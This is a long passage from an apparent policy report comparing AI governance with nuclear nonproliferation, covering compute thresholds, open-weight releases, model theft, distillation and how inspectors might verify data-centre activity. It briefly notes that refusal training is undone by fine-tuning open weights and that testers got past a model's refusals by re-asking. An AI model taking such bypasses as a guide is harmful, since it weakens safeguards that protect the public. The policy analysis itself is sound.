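| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 70 (fewer than 1 to 7,250) |

The low ends of the last column are hard to believe, and mostly show how badly these rates extrapolate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points to slower progress, though it examines the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. The figure of 3,600 chips is therefore fairly cautious.

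### Gains that need scale

The biggest dispute is whether small developers get these savings at all. If the historical trend is right, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. Others that they took from the literature multiplied that gain by less than 10, so the total was under 100-fold.

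They then compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to transformers and from better balancing the number of weights against the amount of training text, two changes that help more at larger scale.

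Experts disagree about how far to trust this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown. Epoch AI finds it plausible but notes that the experiments must be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million weights, and they did not test better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models with improvements in data between 2019 and 2025, also at small scale. Their result seems to attribute most of the progress to data, though they call that reading naive. Better data would be no easier to control than better algorithms, since anyone can copy a file of well-chosen text.

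If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a hobbyist with a few chips has gained little from a decade of progress, but a secret project with 3,600 H100s could use nearly everything the field has learned so far. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the scale at which the estimated gain already exceeds 3,000-fold.

### A fixed threshold

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute requirement keeps falling at the historical rate, then after two years a developer could legally match the result of such a run with an eighth of the compute. Meanwhile, growing budgets would put more models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. The threshold would therefore allow new models as capable as the ones it was written to stop, and cover many that no longer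 stood out. Governments would have to keep lowering it to contain a particular ability, or keep raising it to monitor only the leading models.

The American rule on remote access has the same problem. It lets Chinese companies rent about 760 H100s without a licence. These are far too few for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, but in about three and a half years at the historical rate, or 19 months at Epoch AI's, they would be enough to match that run.

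In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, considers a regime that bans training above a compute threshold and moves all large chip clusters into monitored data centres. As methods improve, the threshold has to fall, and eventually clusters too small to monitor are enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling compute would probably be hopeless. The regime therefore also has to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable because few people can advance the frontier. But a state could refuse to open its classified programmes, and it would be hard to prove that it had none.

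Barnett's regime would go well beyond the nuclear model because it would have to restrict the science itself. The NPT restricts what members do with nuclear material, but promises them the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses. Barnett considers advances in the science almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

A limit on large runs might slow the research even without such policing. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods look unremarkable in small experiments and show their value only at large scale, so researchers without large budgets may never discover them. This slowdown would help a treaty considerably, but it depends on the same uncertain extrapolation.

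### Old abilities and new ones

Matching past AI abilities is getting cheaper, but that doesn't mean anyone will soon be able to build frontier AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper calls this the access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. There is also a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. Leading developers benefit from both better methods and larger budgets, so they can move ahead while others catch up to their earlier models.

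Rising budgets have kept the frontier expensive. The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer that uses 29,000 H100s today would use the equivalent of 725,000 in two years. A follower could then match today's run with 3,600 H100s, but the leader would have about 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

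However, a better model does not always need a larger training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stage of training with a smaller model. So the frontier can advance for a while without bigger runs, but so far it has still required enormous spending.

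An agreement that capped the compute used in training runs would take away the leading developers' main way of staying ahead. Their models would still improve as methods improved, but followers who reached the cap would no longer face a growing gap in compute. A cap could therefore slow progress at the frontier and let more developers reach it.

How much this matters depends on the danger. If a government fears that a rival will gain a military lead, it cares about the gap between them, which chip controls can preserve for years. If it fears that someone will use a model to design a pathogen, the leader's progress does little to reassure it once the necessary ability is cheap to obtain. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to encounter dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare defences before those abilities spread.

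### Centrifuges and the Khan network

A bomb needs about as much fissile material as ever, but the plant needed to make that material is now far smaller. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this change has undermined controls on nuclear technology. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. Kemp writes that it covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

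Centrifuges are much easier to hide than gaseous diffusion plants because they use far less electricity. Gaseous diffusion uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 50 for a modern centrifuge. Producing the 5,400 SWU needed for one significant quantity over a year therefore takes about 1,500 kilowatts with diffusion and about 30 with centrifuges.

Centrifuge know-how spread as the people who had it moved between countries. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts how American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956 and eventually persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. That work led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the European countries that formed Urenco.

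In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that supplied Urenco. He copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, took them home, and helped Pakistan produce bomb-grade uranium in the 1980s. His network then sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. Libya also received plans for a warhead. In October 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

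### Supply and demand

Kemp thinks tighter controls on sellers like Khan would not solve the problem, because countries can build basic centrifuges without outside help or restricted parts. He examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and drew on declassified American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his view, access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because most countries' engineering had improved while the basic centrifuge had hardly changed.

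If so many countries could build the bomb, most must have abstained for some reason other than inability. Kemp argues that they did not want it enough, and he recommends that nonproliferation focus on motives. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are good evidence for this, since all three have enrichment plants but have never built a bomb. American protection made a bomb less necessary, and building one would have alarmed their neighbours and damaged their trade.

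However, a state with a working centrifuge still has more to do before it has a secret plant that can produce a bomb's worth of uranium. Controls can also reduce demand. A leader who expects a bomb to take fifteen years and bring sanctions may never ask for one, and outsiders will see a leader who was not interested. Kemp's evidence shows that controls could not have stopped a determined state, but they may still have deterred others.

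The main reply to Kemp is that controls delayed nuclear programs. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely accepts Kemp's argument in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but sees controls as a temporary hurdle that still slows a state down and limits how well its equipment performs. Libya bought much of what it needed but never got a proper enrichment plant running. Iran obtained its first designs from the Khan network in 1987 and did not begin enriching at Natanz, its main plant, until 2006. Controls were only one cause of these delays, but a decade or two is long enough for governments to change or negotiate.

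AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that export controls on AI can gain time for the country that imposes them but cannot contain the technology. The length of the delay depends on how fast methods improve. If controls hold another country to 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have, they delay it by the halving time multiplied by log₂(k). Cutting its compute to an eighth delays it by two years at the historical rate, or about 11 months at Epoch AI's. A twenty-year delay would require cutting its compute about a billionfold, even at the historical rate.

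Demand is a bigger problem. Most governments could do without nuclear weapons, and many had an ally willing to protect them. Nearly all governments want advanced AI, for their economies as well as their militaries, so an AI regime would lack much of the indifference that made nonproliferation manageable.

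## From possession to use: missiles, copied models and open weights

A government with enough bomb-grade uranium cannot threaten anyone with it until it has built a weapon, is confident that the weapon works, and can deliver it to a target. These steps gave nonproliferation a second barrier behind the controls on fissile material. AI has no barrier of that size, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and start using them the same day.

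### From a bomb to an arsenal

The simplest nuclear weapon, a gun-type bomb, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to exceed the critical mass. The United States trusted this design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. Plutonium releases so many stray neutrons that the reaction in a gun-type bomb would start early and blow the pieces apart. A plutonium bomb needs implosion instead, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. Implosion also allows lighter warheads, which suit missiles. But small timing errors can ruin an implosion, so most nuclear states have wanted to test. The United States carried out 1,030 tests between 1945 and 1992.

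A warhead then needs a bomber, missile or submarine, trained crews, and a command system that can pass on a launch order and prevent a launch without one. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, added up what all this cost the United States. It summarises *Atomic Audit*, the book that came out of a four-year project at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The total from 1940 to 1996 was $5.8 trillion in 1996 dollars, including the future cost of cleaning up. Schwartz breaks it down as follows:

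| Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, testing and building bombs and warheads | $409 billion | 7% |
| Aircraft, missiles, submarines and other means of delivery | $3.2 trillion | 56% |
| Command, control, communications and intelligence | $831 billion | 14% |
| Defence against nuclear attack | $937 billion | 16% |
| Mostly waste and dismantling | about $400 billion | 7% |

Delivery cost about eight times as much as the bombs. Plutonium, enriched uranium and the other special materials cost $165.5 billion from 1948 onwards, less than 3% of the total. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent 84% of its $21.6 billion on producing uranium and plutonium. A country building its first bomb therefore struggles mainly to obtain the material, and only later to pay for an arsenal.

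The biggest uncertainty in these figures is what share of spending on ordinary forces to count, since many aircraft, ships and guns could fire both nuclear and conventional weapons. Schwartz counted 15%, or $1.2 trillion. Without that $1.2 trillion, delivery would still have cost about five times as much as the bombs.

A smaller state can spend far less. The United States built more than 70,000 warheads, partly because the army, navy and air force competed for nuclear missions and received their warheads free from a separate agency. South Africa built six gun-type bombs and could drop them from aircraft it already owned. But even a modest arsenal needs airfields or missiles, which other governments can see. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporters, also restricts sales of missile technology. Upkeep is expensive too. Axios' *U.S. to spend $1 trillion on nuclear weapons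 over next decade* (2025) reports an official projection of $946 billion for American nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034.

These costs help explain why only states have nuclear arsenals, but they would not stop a terrorist group that wanted to set off a single bomb, which it could deliver by lorry or ship. The main obstacle for such a group is getting fissile material.

### The cost of running a copy

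A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The copy works as well as the original, so its new owner does not need a test programme.

Running the model does take chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can barely hold the weights, and in practice an operator would use two standard servers with eight chips each. The 29,000 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore hold about 1,800 copies, each of which could serve many people at once. Whoever trains a model can usually run it on a huge scale straight away, while someone who only obtains the weights is limited by the number of chips they have.

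This difference matters a great deal for economic and military power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country's strength will depend on both how capable its AI agents are and how many chips it has to run them. Even leading developers run short of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity. The shortage may be general, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

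Compute therefore limits uses that need volume, such as automating much of an economy, running thousands of research agents or reading a whole population's messages, but hardly limits uses where one success is enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt at one such attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. These figures use advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs may differ, but they would have to be far higher for compute to be much of an obstacle.

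A cyberattack also needs no missile, because the internet connects the attacker to the target. Some other harms still require physical work. Someone who gets a model to describe a pathogen has to make it in a laboratory and release it, and governments can control the materials and equipment involved. How much protection remains after a model spreads therefore depends on the kind of harm.

### Publishing the weights

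A finished model can spread when its developer publishes the weights, when someone steals them, or when a rival imitates the model through distillation. Publication is the simplest of these. The developer uploads the weights with a licence, and anyone can then download, run and further train the model.

Further training can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo this training with a fairly small set of examples in which the model complies. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes this as easy and inexpensive. Developers of closed models can monitor conversations, ban users and withdraw a model, but none of these measures works on a copy running on someone else's computer. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

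Open-weight releases came regularly in 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Open weights have real benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, companies can adapt it to their own work, and safety researchers can study its internal workings. Chip controls also strengthen a commercial motive for releasing weights. As Krywko points out, a developer short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies host the model on their own hardware.

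The main defences have to come before publication. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, or decide not to publish. AISI thinks that combining measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that nothing available today guarantees safety.

### Theft

A thief needs to copy only one file to steal a model. An employee with access could take it, or a hacker could break into the developer's network and send it out. The developer keeps the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it can reveal missing uranium. The thief avoids the cost of training and gets a model without the monitoring that protects the developer's own service.

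In the best-known leaks of weights, the people responsible already had legitimate access. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. A year later, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. A spy who stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens.

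The large size of a model's weights helps defenders. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A terabyte would take 13 minutes to leave at ten gigabits per second but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the company much longer to notice. Insiders are harder to guard against. Hendrycks and colleagues describe patching known flaws in a developer's systems as a well-defined technical job. They list insider threats among the problems with no clean solution, along with balancing security against productivity.

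### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The distiller sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because they also show how to reach the result.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is controversial. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary heavy user might have.

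American agencies made a broader accusation in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies, including those three and Alibaba, and says the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier. The companies allegedly gained access through cloud providers and grey-market intermediaries, and switched automatically to another route when one closed. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

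That last claim is difficult to assess. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The quantities are also small compared with the data used in training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained a thousand fragments of text, the total would be 16 billion, less than a thousandth of the twenty trillion that might be used to train a large model in its first stage. Distillation probably helps most in the later stage, where a limited number of good examples can improve a model considerably. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it.

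Developers can defend against distillation by looking for linked accounts, blocking suspicious traffic and hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%, though the company can measure this only for distillers it has identified. A distiller who lost 90% of the data could try sending ten times as many requests, but such a large campaign would be easier to notice.

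### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding the date when closed models were at the same level as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI did this for every day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the test scores many times, recalculated the index, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and requiring a strictly higher score instead lengthens the average lag from four months to six.

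*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and finds the first public closed model that reached the same score as an open-weight model. For cybersecurity, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports results from a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. AISI has since compared newer models on harder networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

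| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on simulated networks |
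| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, December 2026 (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The lag is therefore between three and seven months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and only the Soviet government gained a weapon from it. When an open-weight model catches up, anyone with a few servers can run it.

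The true gap may be larger than these figures, partly because closed developers do not always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compares the two kinds of test, suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse than they should.

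A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The lag also shows no clear trend. The general lag has grown slightly from the three-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to October 2025, but the cybersecurity lag has shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI found for most of 2025.

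### Nuclear precedents for a public release

Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. This is true of finished bombs, which no government has ever made publicly available, but less true of nuclear information and civilian equipment.

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of the Manhattan Project that explained the main ways of producing fissile material but left out the details of the weapon, many of which readers could work out. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced an implosion design that experts judged workable. Anyone with such a design would still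 have needed plutonium to build the bomb, whereas a downloaded model is already the finished product.

Civilian reactors are a closer parallel because they produce plutonium. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States shared peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted limits on military use. Hatz finds in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that this sharing sped up proliferation in some cases. India is the clearest case. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

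Like the developer of an open-weight model, the suppliers had handed over something useful and could not control what the recipient did with it. But they kept some influence, because Canada could cut off further help, which it did after the test. A developer that has published its weights has no further supplies to withhold. India also had only one such reactor from Canada, could not copy it instantly, and took well over a decade to get from running it to exploding a device.

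### Holding a model back

Publication is irreversible, but a developer can delay it or start with a small group of users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

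OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and customers could use it through OpenAI's own service. It scored 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's decision alone therefore did little to delay access to roughly this level of ability, although OpenAI could still monitor its users and cut them off.

It took longer for anyone to get a similar model without such supervision. According to Aspen Digital, the security company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have been another Mythos if it had come out six months earlier. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, still slightly below Mythos Preview. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on AISI's newer networks. Defenders therefore had roughly seven months between the arrival of Mythos Preview and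 the first open-weight model that clearly matched it.

Seven months is much shorter than the delays that nuclear controls imposed on Libya and Iran. But it can have a lasting effect in cybersecurity, because flaws fixed in that time stay fixed when attackers get the same tools. The benefit depends on people installing the fixes, which hospitals, small firms and local governments often do slowly. Against a new pathogen, seven months would help less, since vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation usually take years to put in place.

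Withholding a model also makes distillation harder, because rivals cannot train on answers they never see. Rivals can still reach the same ability independently, and the time to prepare ends as soon as any capable developer publishes such a model.

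## Detecting a violation: inspectors, satellites and data centres

Nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating, so an agreement banning certain training runs needs a way to detect them before they finish. Nuclear inspectors face a similar deadline, and over about fifty years they have become good at meeting it at the sites they are allowed to visit. Several of their methods would carry over to data centres, but the most important one, measuring nuclear material, would not.

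### How inspectors count nuclear material

An IAEA inspection starts from the state's own paperwork. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a non-nuclear member of the NPT must declare every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and certain waste sites, and must keep accounts for each one. Inspectors compare the building with its declared floor plan, during construction and afterwards, so that they know where material could leave. Then they check the accounts:

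unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be zero, but measurement errors always leave a gap. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen any.

Inspectors also cannot measure every container precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 300 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief wants 8 kg. The thief could empty eight cans or take a tenth of the contents of 80. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of d tampered cans in a store of N, inspectors must check about N × (1 − 0.1^(1/d)) cans. That is 75 cans if the thief emptied eight, but only nine if the thief took a tenth from 80. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough checks on many cans to find any that are empty, and precise measurements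 on a few to find any that are missing a tenth. Baker puts the agency's target at a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating this work. Once they have measured a container, they close it with a seal that shows any tampering, or leave a camera pointing at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid.

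To find undeclared nuclear activity, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which searches for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows how enriched the uranium is, and the particles are very hard to remove completely. The agency also studies satellite images, but according to Baker it learns of most suspect sites from national intelligence agencies.

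If the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements or requests wider access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. The NPT sets no penalties, so governments then decide what to do. The verification system cost about $150 million in 2022.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

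Until the 1990s, the IAEA inspected almost exclusively sites that states had declared. Iraq, an NPT member, exploited this by running a secret weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors regularly visited. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators left such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and they thought few states could master every step of production. They also considered wider access politically unacceptable and had no good way to find hidden plants.

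Governments responded in 1997 with a template for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including factories that make centrifuges and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country with 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, and many states have not adopted it.

Baker's review of the record suggests that the Additional Protocol made a difference. Inspectors working without it missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. No state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it, but this is a weak test because hardly any state under the protocol has pursued a bomb. The protocol did help inspectors detect undeclared nuclear work in Iran. But these methods only work while the state lets inspectors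 in. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and after the strikes of June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of the country's enriched uranium.

Baker also found that no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb pursued it at other sites, and a government hiding an AI project would probably do the same.

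### Three inspections or seven

Instruments can also leave doubts that only a visit would settle. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to inspect suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and how much spying it feared, not a technical calculation. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

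Over time, inspections became easier to negotiate and nuclear tests became easier to detect. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, and let American monitors live beside a missile factory. An international network, planned to have 300 stations, now records shock waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Better detection removed one objection to a full test ban, but the 1996 treaty banning all tests has still not entered into force because several of the states whose approval it needs have not ratified it.

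### Why detection has to beat breakout

Detecting a violation is useful only if enough breakout time remains for other governments to act before the violator obtains the forbidden capability:

time until the next inspection + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

The IAEA sets its inspection intervals with this in mind, typically one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for ordinary reactor fuel. Critics cited by Baker think these intervals are too long for modern enrichment plants. For example, the Pentagon official Colin Kahl told Congress in February 2023 that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days. Monthly inspections could miss a breakout that short, which is one reason the agency also makes short-notice visits to enrichment plants.

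The problem is worse for AI because a company can legally own an enormous data centre. The data centre's breakout time is the time its chips would need to complete a forbidden training run if the company stopped using them to serve customers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s would take 29 days on 100,000 and about six on 500,000. Large systems are less efficient in practice, which lengthens these times, but better training methods shorten them.

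Periodic visits would therefore be too slow for the largest sites. An agreement would need continuous monitoring, or rules that lengthen breakout time, such as a limit on how fast chips can exchange data. It would also need a way to respond quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that gathering chips into monitored facilities provides one, because the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point.

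### Finding the chips

An AI inspectorate would have to find the chips and then work out what they were computing. Two studies from July 2025 examine the options in detail. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes from Oxford, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND study led by the same Baker who reviewed the nuclear record. The table combines their main proposals with those that Koopmanschap and Barten assess.

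| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, and perhaps where it is | Smuggled or unregistered chips, and what any chip computes | Proposal, though some chips already carry secure identifiers |
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Sites below about 10 megawatts, disguised sites, and the work inside | In use |
| Power-grid records | Large, steady electricity use | Sites with their own generators, and the difference between AI and other heavy users | Records exist, but outsiders need the host country's help |
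| Security features on chips | The code and data a chip processes | Chips without the features, and hidden flaws in the design | Basic features exist, but the treaty version is a design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Traffic on links without a tap | Design |
| Power sensors | The amount and rhythm of electricity use | The content of the work, and some disguised training | Laboratory tests |
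| Re-running declared work | Whether a declared run really produced the declared model | Runs that nobody declared | Design |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know | Small, loyal teams | Available now |

A registry needs a reliable way to identify each chip. An H100 contains a secret cryptographic key that can prove its identity over the internet, but experts are unsure whether such keys would withstand a determined attack. For physical inspections, Harack and colleagues mention the much simpler method of gluing glitter onto the hardware and photographing it. The random pattern is difficult to copy, so an inspector can later identify the hardware by comparing it with the photograph.

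The existing supply of chips is partly documented. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced. That figure is a rough guess, but a million H100s would be enough for more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

Satellite images are most useful for sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts. These sites usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled plant on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One automated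 classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

Electricity records are of similarly limited use for identifying AI data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. At 10 megawatts an AI site is one of many such customers, and at 100 kilowatts it looks like one of millions of ordinary businesses.

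For now, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is large enough to find, since it draws about 40 megawatts, well above the level needed for reliable detection in satellite images.

### Checking what the chips compute

After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to learn what it is doing. The most direct way is to use its chips. Some can already check that only approved software starts up, process encrypted data, and certify which program ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise evidence, but it has serious unsolved problems. A state would have to trust chips that a rival's companies might have designed or made. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no one knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip.

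Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because their own chips can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. A network tap, for example, would copy the data passing between AI chips so that an analyst could check whether it matched the declared work. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused effort. Adding new security features to the AI chips themselves would take years, since manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones.

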